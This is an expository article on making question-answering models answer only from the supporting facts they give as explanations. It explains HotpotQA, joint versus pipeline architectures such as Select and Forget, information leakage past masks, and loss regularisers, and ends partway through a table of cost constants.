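# Making question-answering models answer from the facts they give as their explanation

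## The task, the data and the gap between an explanation and its answer

Explainable question answering is the task of answering a question and explaining the answer so that a user can understand why the system chose it. Some systems colour the input words by importance, and others generate a justification in prose. Many list supporting facts, which are sentences from the supplied text given as the reasons for the answer. Much of this format's appeal is that readers can check the list without knowing anything about machine learning.

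The check is of little use, though, if the answer came from somewhere else. In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) manually inspected the outputs of two well-known systems and found correct answers whose source sentence was missing from the explanation. These systems lack coupling, the degree to which an answer depends only on the facts presented as its explanation. Researchers still disagree about how to achieve coupling and whether the obvious methods achieve it.

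### The HotpotQA dataset

Much of this work uses *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 112,779 questions about English Wikipedia. Crowd workers saw the opening paragraphs of two articles and wrote a question that requires both. In most cases one article links to the other, and the linked person or thing serves as a bridge. For example, to find the birthday of Radiohead's singer, one must first find out who the singer is. The remaining questions compare two similar things, such as two bands by their number of members.

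The workers also supplied the answer and marked the sentences a reader needs to reach it. These sentences are the gold facts, since the field uses "gold" for whatever the annotators marked as correct. An answer is yes, no or a span, which is an unbroken stretch of words copied from the text.

In the dataset's distractor setting, a system receives ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are the gold paragraphs from which the worker wrote the question. The other eight are distractors, which Yang and colleagues retrieved from Wikipedia with the question as the search query, so that they share vocabulary with it. Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2019), in *Answering while Summarizing*, counted an average of 1,162 words of text per question in the development set, and an average of 2.4 gold sentences. (There is also a harder setting, in which the system must search the opening paragraphs of all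 Wikipedia articles. Schuff and colleagues leave it aside.)

The gold facts are good but not perfect. When Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand, they judged that 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and that 2% had no answer in the text. Crowd workers agreed less often about the supporting facts than about the answers, perhaps because choosing facts is more subjective. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a cross-lingual benchmark for questions of this kind, also warns that exact support labels are not exhaustive, so a system may be marked wrong for finding a different chain of sentences that is just as correct.

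HotpotQA is old by the standards of the field but is still used. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports an evaluation on all 7,405 validation questions in the distractor setting, and other work from 2026 uses the same ten-paragraph format to study current language models.

### A correct answer with the wrong explanation

One question in the dataset asks for the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of. The answer follows from two gold facts, that Ghanzi is a town in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, in western Botswana, and that the Kalahari covers 900,000 square kilometres.

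The baseline system of Yang and colleagues answered this question correctly, with 900,000 square kilometres. Its explanation consisted of the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi. It left out the sentence with the Kalahari's area, the only gold fact that contains the answer.

This output does fairly well on the usual scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed items that are gold) and recall (the share of gold items that are listed). The answer gets an F1 of 1. The facts get an F1 of 0.5, because one of the two listed facts is gold and one of the two gold facts is listed, making precision and recall both one half. Yet a user cannot verify the figure from this explanation, because it identifies the desert but does not give its area.

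### How the joint model works

The system that produced this output is a joint model, which predicts the answer and the facts from one shared encoding of the text, through two separate outputs. Nishida and colleagues describe it layer by layer, and the gap between answer and explanation is visible in those steps.

1. An embedding layer turns every word of the question and of the ten paragraphs into a vector, a list of numbers.
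2. A recurrent network, which processes text word by word in both directions, adjusts each vector to its context. Attention layers then compare the paragraphs with the question and with themselves. The result is the shared encoding, in which the vector of a word can carry information from far away in the text.
3. The fact output builds a vector for each sentence from the positions at its two ends. A small classifier converts this into a probability that the sentence is a supporting fact. The system lists every sentence whose probability exceeds a threshold (0.4 in the version that Nishida and colleagues trained).
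4. The answer output predicts whether the answer is yes, no or a span, and, for a span, the word at which it starts and the word at which it ends. It can place these two words anywhere in the ten paragraphs.

Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, changed the encoding so that the order of the paragraphs no longer matters. Their version encodes each paragraph separately, with the same weights, and converts the scores for all possible spans into probabilities only at the end. Schuff and colleagues started from this improved version, which keeps the two separate outputs.

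In step 4, the sentence vectors from the fact output also feed into the answer output, so what the model learns about picking facts can improve its answers. The improvement is small. When Yang and colleagues removed the training on gold facts, answer F1 on the development set fell from 58.28 to 56.19. But the answer output receives the vectors of all sentences, including those that fall below the threshold, so the model's choice of facts does not restrict which sentences it can use to answer.

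Training does not repair this. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the gold labels. The loss here is a sum of four cross-entropies:

$$L = L_{\text{type}} + L_{\text{start}} + L_{\text{end}} + L_{\text{facts}}$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so it is zero when the model was certain of that option and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For the type, the start and the end of the answer there is one correct option each. For the facts, the model makes a yes-or-no prediction about every sentence, and the cross-entropies add up:

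$$L_{\text{facts}} = -\sum_{i} \left[ s_i \log p_i + (1 - s_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that sentence $i$ is a supporting fact, and $s_i$ is 1 if the annotators marked it and 0 otherwise.

Each of the four terms compares one prediction with its gold label, so none of them measures whether the predicted answer fits the predicted facts. In an invented example for the Ghanzi question, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, 0.1 to the sentence with the Kalahari's area, and 0.8 to the irrelevant sentence about Ghanzi's size. With natural logarithms, and leaving out the other sentences, the fact term is about 0.11 + 2.30 + 1.61 = 4.02, whether the model answers "900,000 square kilometres" or gives a figure for the town.

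A model that drove all four terms to zero would produce answers and facts that match, since both would be gold. But the match would come from getting each right separately, so when the model gets one wrong, nothing keeps the other consistent with it.

The problem is more troubling when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose the model takes its answer from the sentence about the size of Ghanzi. That sentence is the accurate explanation for the mistake, but training lowers its probability because it is not gold, and raises the probabilities of the two Kalahari sentences, which had no part in the answer. Schuff and colleagues observe that the loss favours the gold explanation over one that explains the answer the model gave.

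The gold facts are useful to a reader because they let her check the answer. With both Kalahari sentences in front of her, she can learn the area of the desert and see that the model's figure is wrong. But the facts don't explain the answer. She still doesn't know where the figure came from, or whether the same thing will happen with the next question.

### Silent facts, unused facts and faithfulness

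Schuff and colleagues require an explanation to contain all the information the model used for its answer and nothing else, whether the answer is right or wrong. An explanation can fail by leaving out a fact the model used (a silent fact) or by including one it did not use (an unused fact). In the Ghanzi output, the sentence with the Kalahari's area is a silent fact, and the sentence about Ghanzi's size is very likely an unused one.

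The hedge is there because silent facts are easier to prove than unused ones. An answer span has a position in the text, so anyone can check whether it lies in a listed sentence. When Schuff and colleagues retrained the model of Qi and colleagues and ran it on the development set, 11.55% of the answers lay outside the selected facts. The true rate of silent facts may well be higher, since an unlisted sentence can lead the model to an answer in a listed one. For example, if the system had listed only the Kalahari's area, it could still have used the sentence connecting Ghanzi with the Kalahari. The output does not show whether a listed fact went unused. Schuff and colleagues inferred this from the lack of any visible relation between the fact and the answer, which is a human judgement about relevance and only indirect evidence about what happened inside the model.

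This is an instance of the more general distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Earlier work often conflated the two. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer was correct.

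*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility can vary independently. It starts with a system whose explanation is both faithful and plausible, then replaces that system with one that decides in a different way but gives the same explanation word for word. Users will find the explanation exactly as convincing as before because the text is the same, but it is no longer faithful.

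Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They also argue that neither gold labels nor human ratings can test faithfulness, because gold labels record what people think a model should have used and ratings record what people find convincing. A high F1 on HotpotQA's supporting facts is therefore evidence that a system finds the sentences a person would choose, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from them.

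A model can give an explanation that does not determine its answer. Let $q$ be the question, $C$ the supplied text, $E$ the explanation and $a$ the answer. The joint model computes $E$ and $a$ side by side, each as a function of $q$ and $C$. If the explanation determined the answer, $a$ would be a function of $q$ and $E$ alone, and rewriting the sentences outside $E$ would not change $a$ as long as $E$ stayed the same. The joint model does not guarantee this, because it computes $a$ from all of $C$.

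Language models have since replaced these architectures, but the gap between explanation and answer remains. In the *ProvenAI* evaluation, the system cited the right sources at a rate of 71.55% but answered correctly only 53.53% of the time. Some of that difference is probably an artefact of the scoring, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, but citing the right sources clearly does not guarantee a correct answer. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) breaks HotpotQA questions into pieces of reasoning and reports that models overrode the retrieved evidence in 42.3% of those pieces.

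Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large current model, write out its reasoning about HotpotQA questions and then answer in a separate step, with both the reasoning and the paragraphs in view. Deleting the reasoning changed 23.9% of the answers, while deleting all the paragraphs changed 6.9%. The paragraphs, which are the text a user would check, therefore had little influence of their own at the answering step, although they had already shaped the reasoning.

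### Three views of the remedy

The first view is that one part of the system should select facts and another should answer from those facts alone, so that the explanation contains everything the answer could be based on. Schuff and colleagues built such a model, Select and Forget. Its risk is that if the first part misses a fact, the second cannot use it.

The second view is that the joint model can stay as it is if its loss includes a regulariser, an extra term that penalises mismatches between the answer and the facts. The answer can still draw on the whole text, but training only gives the model a tendency to keep its answer consistent with the facts, and this may not hold for every new question.

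The third view is that neither remedy makes the explanation determine the answer. A model can select its facts first and still reach the answer by a shortcut, such as picking the only area those facts mention, or by using traces of the discarded text that remain in the encoding. Defenders of this view can cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat the idea that a design is "inherently interpretable" as a claim until someone has tested it.

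## First view: the answerer should read only the selected facts

A hierarchical model builds the coupling between explanation and answer into its architecture. Its selector picks facts from the supplied text, based on the question, to form the explanation, $E = s(q, C)$. Its answerer then computes the answer from only the question and the explanation, $a = g(q, E)$. A sentence that the selector drops can therefore affect the answer only by changing which other sentences the selector keeps, and the user can see those.

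This holds for wrong answers as well as right ones, and for questions unlike any in the training data. It also holds no matter how large and opaque the answerer is, because it depends only on what text goes in. But the answerer must receive nothing else, and some designs meet that condition less well than they appear to.

### Origins in text classification

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early model of this kind to predict the ratings in beer reviews. One network, the generator, decides for each word of a review whether to keep it. Another network, the encoder, reads only the kept words and predicts the rating. Nobody told the model which words matter, so it had to learn this from the ratings, by minimising a cost:

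$$\text{cost} = \lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ is the true rating, and $z_t$ is 1 if the generator keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The first term is the squared error of a prediction made from the kept words. The second penalizes each word kept, and the third penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours unbroken phrases. Without the length penalty, the generator could keep the whole review, which would contain everything the encoder used but would not explain the prediction.

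The difficulty is in the training. A computer trains a network by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the cost changes as each weight changes. But a word is either in or out, so a tiny change to the generator's weights usually leaves the selection as it was, and the gradient is zero. Lei and colleagues therefore had the generator choose at random, with learned probabilities, and minimised the expected cost. Its gradient is

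$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost} \cdot \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\right]$$

with respect to the generator's weights. The computer can estimate the right-hand side from a few sampled selections. In effect, each training step lowers the probability of a sampled selection in proportion to its cost.

The method selected relevant words. When predicting appearance ratings, the better version of the model kept 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the words it kept came from sentences that annotators had labelled as describing appearance. A model that weighted words by attention reached 80.6% with about the same amount of text.

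But sampling makes training erratic. When Jain, Pinter and colleagues retrained Lei's model on short film-review sentences for *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), the F1 of one version ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random seed. They also found that the generator tended to end up keeping either the whole text or none of it.

Their own method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training the parts one after another. The first model learns the task from the full text, but they use it only to score each word's importance. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words, say the top fifth, and a new classifier trains on those words alone. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because that model doesn't make the final prediction.

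FRESH lost less accuracy when the text was more redundant. On full film reviews, its best version kept 30% of the words and scored an F1 of 0.94, against 0.95 for a model that read everything. On the single sentences, which average 17 words, it kept 20% and scored 0.81 against 0.90; the three or four words left are often too few to tell whether a sentence is praise.

Jain and colleagues call such explanations faithful by construction, but they limit this claim to which text the classifier could use. The design does not show why the extractor chose that text or how the classifier reasoned from it. The classifier cannot rely on facts left out of the explanation, but it may ignore some of the facts included.

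The selector is easier to train on HotpotQA because it can learn directly from the gold facts. But such labels are expensive, and *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) has since worked on multi-sentence questions without such labels.

### Select and Forget

Schuff and colleagues apply the idea to HotpotQA with a hierarchical model called Select and Forget. It keeps most of the joint model it is based on and has about 100 million parameters, compared with 99 million in the original. It works in four steps.

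1. Recurrent and self-attention layers turn the question and the ten paragraphs into two different encodings, one for choosing facts and one for answering.
2. From the fact encoding, the model predicts which sentences are relevant. These sentences are the explanation.
3. In the answer encoding, the model replaces the vectors of every unselected sentence with zeros. This is the "forgetting".
4. The model joins the remaining vectors to those of the question and predicts the type of the answer, its first word and its last word, in the same way as the joint model.

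For the question about the desert surrounding Ghanzi, if step 2 selects both gold facts, step 3 removes everything else, including the sentence about the size of the town, and step 4 can find the answer, 900,000 square kilometres, in what is left.

Step 2 may repeat the baseline's mistake and select the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari along with the one about the town's size. The joint model could still take its answer from the unlisted sentence about the desert's area. Select and Forget has replaced that sentence with a row of zeros, so it will probably give the town's area instead. The answer is worse, but the explanation is more useful because a reader who sees the sentence about the town can tell what went wrong. Consistent with this, Select and Forget answers somewhat fewer questions correctly than the joint model.

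### What can leak past the mask

In the design that Schuff and colleagues published, the recurrent and self-attention layers run in step 1 and the mask comes in step 3. By then, the vectors of a kept sentence may already contain information from a dropped one. Their claim that the architecture ensures that the model uses only information from the explanation is therefore stronger than the design supports. *Explainable question answering beyond F1* (2020), a master's thesis from the University of Stuttgart that analyses the same weaknesses, makes a similar claim about an architecture that "guarantees" that no fact predicted to be irrelevant plays a part in the answer.

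Jain and colleagues point out that in a network of this kind, the vector for one word may encode information from any or all of the other words in the text. They were explaining why colouring words by their attention weights is misleading, but the point applies just as well to deleting vectors.

The description that Qi and colleagues give of the underlying model suggests two routes for a leak. Their recurrent encoder reads each paragraph as a whole, so information can pass between sentences of the same paragraph. Their self-attention layers then run over the question and the context together, so information can pass from the context into the vectors of the question. Select and Forget never masks the question. (Whether attention can also carry information directly from one paragraph to another is not clear from their description.)

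Suppose the paragraphs for the Ghanzi question also gave the area of the Namib, another desert, and the selector kept the two sentences about area but dropped the one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari. An answerer that read only those two sentences would have to guess, unless it had learned during training where Ghanzi is. In Select and Forget, the question's vectors may already contain the link to the Kalahari before the mask is applied, so the model could still choose the right figure. The explanation would then include the answer but omit the fact needed to choose it.

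Two of Schuff and colleagues' measurements bear on whether this happens in practice, but neither is conclusive. After masking, 1.53% of answers still lay in unselected sentences, compared with 11.55% for the joint model. The masked figure is probably above zero because zeroing a sentence's vectors leaves its positions in place, so the answer output can still point to them.

In the other measurement, deleting up to four unselected sentences from the text and rerunning the model changed 13.91% of the answers, against 16.39% for the joint model. An answer can change even if the answerer reads only the selected facts, because the deletion happens before step 1 and can change which facts the selector picks.

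A cleaner test would hold the selection fixed, rewrite the unselected sentences and count how many answers change. Any change would show a leak from the unselected sentences. Schuff and colleagues do not report such a test, so the size of the leak in their trained model is unknown and may be small.

A simple way to close both routes is to re-encode the words of the selected sentences with a network that has not processed the other sentences. Lei's encoder and the FRESH classifier work this way. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, go further and encode each sentence separately, paired with the question. Their model makes one prediction from each sentence and returns the one with the highest confidence, along with the sentence it came from.

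On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, this method reached 90.1% accuracy without any annotated facts. BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018, reached 90.2% when it read the whole document. The method did much worse on film reviews, with 60.6% against 90.1%. Glockner and colleagues attribute this mainly to reviews that contain evidence for both verdicts.

They also let their model choose the question without any sentence, because some examples can be solved without context. Encoding afresh doesn't prevent this, because it controls only what the answerer receives from the supplied text, and the answerer can still use what it learned in training.

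With current language models, information can also leak through ordinary text, such as the reasoning that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote out in the experiment of Li, Shi and Li. If a developer gives the answerer the selected sentences along with reasoning that the model wrote after reading all the paragraphs, that reasoning may summarize the text that the selector dropped.

### A pipeline that can decline to answer

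*Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension* (Nishida, Nishida and colleagues, 2021) presents a pipeline for HotpotQA with an extraction module and an answer module, each with its own copy of BERT. The extraction module reads the question and the passage, with a special marker before each sentence, and turns the vector at each marker into a probability that the sentence belongs in the explanation. The answer module then encodes the words of the question and the selected sentences again, without reusing the extraction module's vectors.

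The answerer still has to answer when the selector misses a fact, as happened in Select and Forget with the Ghanzi question. Training on HotpotQA makes this worse. Every question in the dataset has an answer, so training rewards guessing even when the evidence is incomplete. A model can learn reasoning shortcuts, which reach the right answer without using all the evidence. Nishida and colleagues therefore added a fourth label, "Can Not Answer", to yes, no and span.

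The label also lets the answer module ask for more evidence, in a loop:

1. The extraction module selects every sentence whose probability exceeds a threshold.
2. The answer module reads the selection. If it gives an answer, the loop ends.
3. If it predicts "Can Not Answer", the pipeline adds the most probable sentence not yet selected and returns to step 2. It stops adding once the explanation has five sentences.

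Suppose the extraction module assigns a probability of 0.9 to the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, 0.8 to the sentence about the town's size, and 0.1 to the sentence with the Kalahari's area. With a threshold of 0.5, it selects the first two. A well-trained answer module should then predict "Can Not Answer", because neither sentence gives the desert's area. If the sentence with the area is the next most probable, the pipeline adds it, and the module can answer 900,000 square kilometres. The explanation now contains both gold facts and an unnecessary sentence about the town's size. The loop can add sentences but never removes them, so its explanations tend to be complete but too long.

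(The full system has one more part. Ten paragraphs are usually too long for BERT, which reads at most 512 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. A separate ranker picks the three most promising pairs of paragraphs, and the pipeline runs on each pair. The system then returns the result with the best combination of a high ranking and a low probability of "Can Not Answer". This does not weaken the coupling, since each candidate answer still comes from a module that read only the sentences listed with it.)

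### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Nishida and colleagues first train the modules separately, with the gold facts as input to the answer module. They then train them together, so that the extraction module learns which selections the answer module can use. Here they face the same obstacle as Lei and colleagues, because selecting a sentence is a yes-or-no choice and has no useful gradient. (Step 3 of Select and Forget contains such a choice too, but Schuff and colleagues do not describe how training deals with it.)

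Their solution is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. For each sentence $i$, with probability $p_i$, the computer draws two random numbers $g_i$ and $g_i'$ from the Gumbel distribution, which means calculating $-\log(-\log u)$ for a random $u$ between 0 and 1. It selects the sentence if

$$g_i + \log p_i > g_i' + \log(1 - p_i)$$

This happens with probability exactly $p_i$, so the computer is sampling from the extraction module's own predictions. The advantage of writing it this way is that the comparison has a smooth counterpart:

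$$z_i = \frac{\exp\left((g_i + \log p_i)/\tau\right)}{\exp\left((g_i + \log p_i)/\tau\right) + \exp\left((g_i' + \log(1 - p_i))/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature $\tau$, here 0.5, controls how close $z_i$ stays to 0 or 1. If a sentence has a probability of 0.1 and the random number $g_i$ exceeds $g_i'$ by 1, $z_i$ is about 0.08. The model rounds this to 0 when it computes the answer, so the answer module does not receive the sentence. The gradient is calculated as if the model had used 0.08, so a small change in $p_i$ has an effect and the extraction module can learn. The gradient is only approximate, because it belongs to a slightly different function from the one that produced the answer.

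What the modules should ideally maximise is the probability of the gold answer $A$ over all possible selections $R$. This would mean running the answer module on every set of sentences, and 20 sentences already form more than a million sets. Nishida and colleagues use an upper bound on the loss instead, which follows from Jensen's inequality:

$$-\log \sum_{R} P(A \mid R, q)\, P(R \mid q, C) \;\le\; -\sum_{R} P(R \mid q, C) \log P(A \mid R, q)$$

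The right-hand side is the answer module's average loss over random selections, and we can estimate it from a single sampled selection. Lowering this average also lowers the upper bound on the left-hand side.

The bound is stricter than the original loss. Suppose there are two equally likely selections, and the answer module gives the gold answer a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The original loss, on the left side, is then 0.69, and the bound, on the right side, is 1.20. The bound therefore imposes a larger penalty than the original loss on an extraction module that supplies good evidence only half the time.

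When a sampled selection lacks any of the gold facts, Nishida and colleagues change the correct label to "Can Not Answer", so that the answer module learns to recognise insufficient evidence. They also create an unanswerable version of every question by swapping one gold paragraph for a similar-looking wrong one. With these labels, the answer loss alone would not be enough to train the extraction module, which could select nothing. The answer module could then predict "Can Not Answer", and the loss would be close to zero.

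Two further terms work against this. One is the usual cross-entropy between the predicted facts and the gold facts. The other is a hinge penalty, which is zero when a condition holds and grows with the size of the violation:

$$L_{\text{NA}} = \max\left(0,\; \max_{r \in \hat{R}} u_r - \max_{i \in S_A} u_i\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is the raw score of sentence $i$ before it is converted to a probability, $\hat{R}$ is the sampled selection, and $S_A$ is the set of sentences that contain the gold answer. The penalty is zero if some sentence with the answer scores at least as high as every selected sentence. In the Ghanzi example, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to raw scores that differ by about 4.4, which is the penalty. Training then raises the score of the sentence with the desert's area relative to the one that places Ghanzi. The penalty does not help the model select sentences that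 link the question to the answer without containing it, so the model depends on the cross-entropy term for those.

The total loss is the answer loss, plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy on the facts, plus the hinge penalty.

### Results in the two settings

Nishida and colleagues compared the pipeline with a joint model, also based on BERT, in two settings. One is the usual distractor setting, where every question has an answer and the models must give one. In the other, the ten paragraphs come from a simple search of Wikipedia by word overlap, which often misses gold facts. If any gold fact is missing, the correct response is "Can Not Answer". Exact match is the percentage of responses identical to the gold one.

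| Setting | Model | Answer exact match | Answer F1 | Fact precision | Fact recall | Fact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Pipeline | 58.6 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 89.1 | 79.8 |
| Distractor | Joint model | 58.4 | 72.8 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Search, may decline | Pipeline | 80.2 | 83.3 | 36.1 | 71.4 | 43.2 |
| Search, may decline | Joint model | 75.7 | 79.2 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 52.7 |

In the distractor setting, the answers are equally good when the answerer reads only the selected facts. This is the best evidence for the first view, since it suggests that an answerer can be just as accurate without seeing most of the text. On the official test set, the pipeline's answer F1 was 72.5, close to the 73.6 of a more elaborate system built on the same size of BERT.

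The pipeline lists more sentences, which lowers its precision on the facts. This is partly because Nishida and colleagues chose the pipeline's threshold to give the best answers and the joint model's threshold to give the best facts. Some of the extra sentences are also useful. For a question about the sequel to a game that U.S. Gold published in 1992, the annotators marked a sentence about *Flashback* and a sentence about *Fade to Black*, but left out the sentence saying that one is the sequel to the other. The pipeline included it. But we can't tell from a few chosen examples how many of the extra sentences are like this, and the rest may well be unused facts.

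The pipeline's better result with search may partly reflect how well it declines unanswerable questions. About 72% of the questions in this setting are unanswerable, so a system that always declined would get an exact match of about 72. When exactly one gold fact was missing, the pipeline declined 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the joint model. Shortcuts are easiest in this case, because the sentence with the answer may be present while the one that links it to the question is absent.

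But the pipeline also declined 25.3% of the answerable questions, against 13.3% for the joint model. Calculating from the published figures, the pipeline got about 44% of the answerable questions exactly right and the joint model about 51%. The pipeline's whole advantage comes from declining more often, not from reading better, though this is useful where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

Training the modules together was essential. Without it, exact match in this setting fell from 80.2 to 66.6, which is worse than always declining to answer. Exact match was 73.5 without the hinge penalty and 74.6 without the cross-entropy loss on the facts.

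The label doesn't catch every incomplete selection either. The pipeline's selection lacked at least one gold fact for 837 of the 2,089 answerable questions, and the pipeline declined only 41.9% of these. It may have been right to answer some of the others. One question asks who wrote the novel behind *The Stand*, a miniseries with the actor Gary Sinise, and mentions that he has won several awards. The pipeline left out the gold fact about his awards, which isn't needed to find the author. In other cases the answer module may have taken a shortcut within the selected sentences, and encoding them afresh does not prevent that.

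### Selecting the explanation again after answering

A pipeline can select sentences before it answers without ensuring that the answer is based on the explanation it gives. Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020) present a three-step system called QUARK in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*. First, a version of BERT scores each sentence for relevance to the question, using only the sentence's own paragraph as context. A second model then reads the best-scoring sentences and answers the question. Finally, a third model scores all the sentences in the ten paragraphs again, this time given the answer, and the system presents the best-scoring set from this step as the explanation.

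QUARK's answerer reads as many sentences as fit into 508 tokens, along with the title and first sentence of each paragraph they come from. The text for a question averages 1,106 tokens, so the answerer may read nearly half of it. The explanation is a much shorter list, which can omit sentences the answerer read and include others it did not. Nishida and colleagues also criticize QUARK's answer module for relying on information outside the predicted facts.

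In the distractor setting, QUARK reached an answer F1 of 81.21 and a fact F1 of 86.97, and its combined score for answers and facts beat all earlier systems based on BERT. Selecting the facts again after choosing an answer accounted for 1.62 points of the fact F1. This second selection separates the explanation from the answer, but it also improved the explanation score because that score measures agreement with the annotators.

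Groeneveld and colleagues also report that the last step finds exactly the gold facts for 65.9% of the questions that QUARK answers correctly and 50.9% of those it gets wrong. So in about half of its mistakes, QUARK presents the evidence for the correct answer next to a different answer. Sometimes the answerer may have read those sentences and misinterpreted them, or given the right answer in slightly different words. The user cannot tell, because QUARK does not show what the answerer read. It could instead show the sentences from the first step, which are the ones the answerer was given, but the user would then have to check up to half of the original text.

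## Second view: a penalty in the loss can tie the answer to the facts

An answerer that reads only the selected facts cannot recover when the selector drops a sentence it needs. A less strict method lets the answerer read the whole text and uses training, or marks in the input, to make the answer depend more on the facts the model presents. This is meant to keep the accuracy of the joint model while still giving explanations that match its answers.

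### The case for leaving the whole text readable

Schuff and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a model fails to select the right facts. The joint model answered 51.5% of questions exactly right when its explanation contained all the gold facts, and 25.8% when it contained none of them. For Select and Forget the figures were 50.4% and 20.6%, so a bad selection hurts it more. But only 1.8% of Select and Forget's explanations contained no gold facts. Explanations that miss one gold fact out of two or three are probably the more common problem, and these figures leave them out.

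An earlier experiment found a larger drop in performance. In *Answering while Summarizing*, Nishida and colleagues let a joint model choose answers only from the sentences it had picked as facts. Its answer F1 fell from 68.7 to 63.6, although almost every answer in the dataset lies in a gold sentence. They concluded that learning to pick facts helps a model answer, but that the model's picks were not accurate enough to restrict its answers to those sentences.

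Alkhaldi, Chu and Kurohashi, in *Flexibly Focusing on Supporting Facts, Using Bridge Links*, propose a compromise in which a selector marks sentences in a pair of paragraphs and a separate answerer reads both paragraphs in full, with tags around the marked sentences. They compared this with an answerer that reads only the marked sentences and one that reads everything without tags. All the models use RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the scores are for answers on the HotpotQA development set.

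| What the answerer reads | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs, no tags | 63.84 | 77.80 |
| Only the selected facts | 61.78 | 75.20 |
| Both paragraphs, selected facts tagged | 61.80 | 75.79 |
| The same, trained together with the selector | 64.80 | 78.46 |
| Both paragraphs, gold facts tagged | 66.71 | 80.14 |

The tags alone helped very little. Without joint training, the answerer that could read everything did almost as badly as the one that could read only the selected facts, apparently because it relied on tags that were often wrong. Training it together with the selector fixed this. Alkhaldi and colleagues suggest that the answerer then learns how much to rely on the tags, since a mistake caused by a wrong selection adds to the loss.

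They give no result for a strict answerer with the same joint training, so the table doesn't show that a soft tie is more accurate under equal conditions. The later pipeline of Nishida and colleagues trained a strict answerer together with its selector and matched a joint model in the distractor setting. Both points weaken the accuracy argument for a soft tie.

There is a better argument in the labels. When Alkhaldi and colleagues sampled 20 questions, they found five whose gold facts left out a sentence that a reader needs. One question asks whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam titles. The annotators marked a sentence saying that "he" won the French Open men's doubles in 1984, but not the sentence before it, which says that "he" is Leconte. A selector that learns from such labels will tend to drop the sentence with the name, and an answerer that reads only the selection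 must then guess whom the pronoun refers to. (Twenty questions are too few to put a reliable figure on how common this is.)

Another of their examples shows the drawback of letting the answerer use untagged text. The question asks which other Mexican Formula One driver has finished on the podium, besides the Force India driver born in 1990. The selector marked two sentences about Sergio Pérez, the Force India driver, and missed the one about Pedro Rodríguez. The strict answerer gave Pérez, the only driver it could name. The flexible one found the correct answer, Rodríguez, in the untagged text. But the explanation contains only the two sentences about Pérez, so the sentence that gave the answer is a silent fact.

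### A cost for each combination of answer and explanation

An extra term in the loss could make such outputs rarer without forbidding them. Most models for this task don't have one. *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (2021), for example, adds up separate cross-entropies for the facts, the answer span and the answer type, and gives the facts twice the weight of the other two. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) also uses separate losses for supporting sentences and answer spans. Changing the weights on these losses changes how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized, but the penalty for a wrong fact still doesn't depend on the answer.

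The regulariser of Schuff and colleagues makes it depend on the answer. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, traces the regularised model back to *Explainable question answering beyond F1*, the master's thesis from 2020. The term assigns a constant cost to each combination of a right or wrong answer with a gold or non-gold explanation, and weights each cost by the probability of that combination:

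$$J = p_a (1 - p_e)\, c_1 + (1 - p_a)\left[\, p_e\, c_2 + (1 - p_e)\, c_3 \,\right]$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability the model gives the gold answer, which is the probability of the answer's first word times that of its last word, and $p_e$ is the probability it gives the gold facts. Training minimises $L + J$, where $L$ is the joint model's usual sum of four cross-entropies.

The constants are settings that the developer must choose before training. These are the values that Schuff and colleagues chose for the joint model and for Select and Forget:

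| Answer | Explanation | Constant | Joint model | Select and Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold facts | none | 0 | 0 |
| Gold | Other | $c_1$ | 4.96 | 1.18 |
| Wrong | Gold facts | $c_2$ | 2.02 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Other | $c_3$ | 3.10 | 1.61 |

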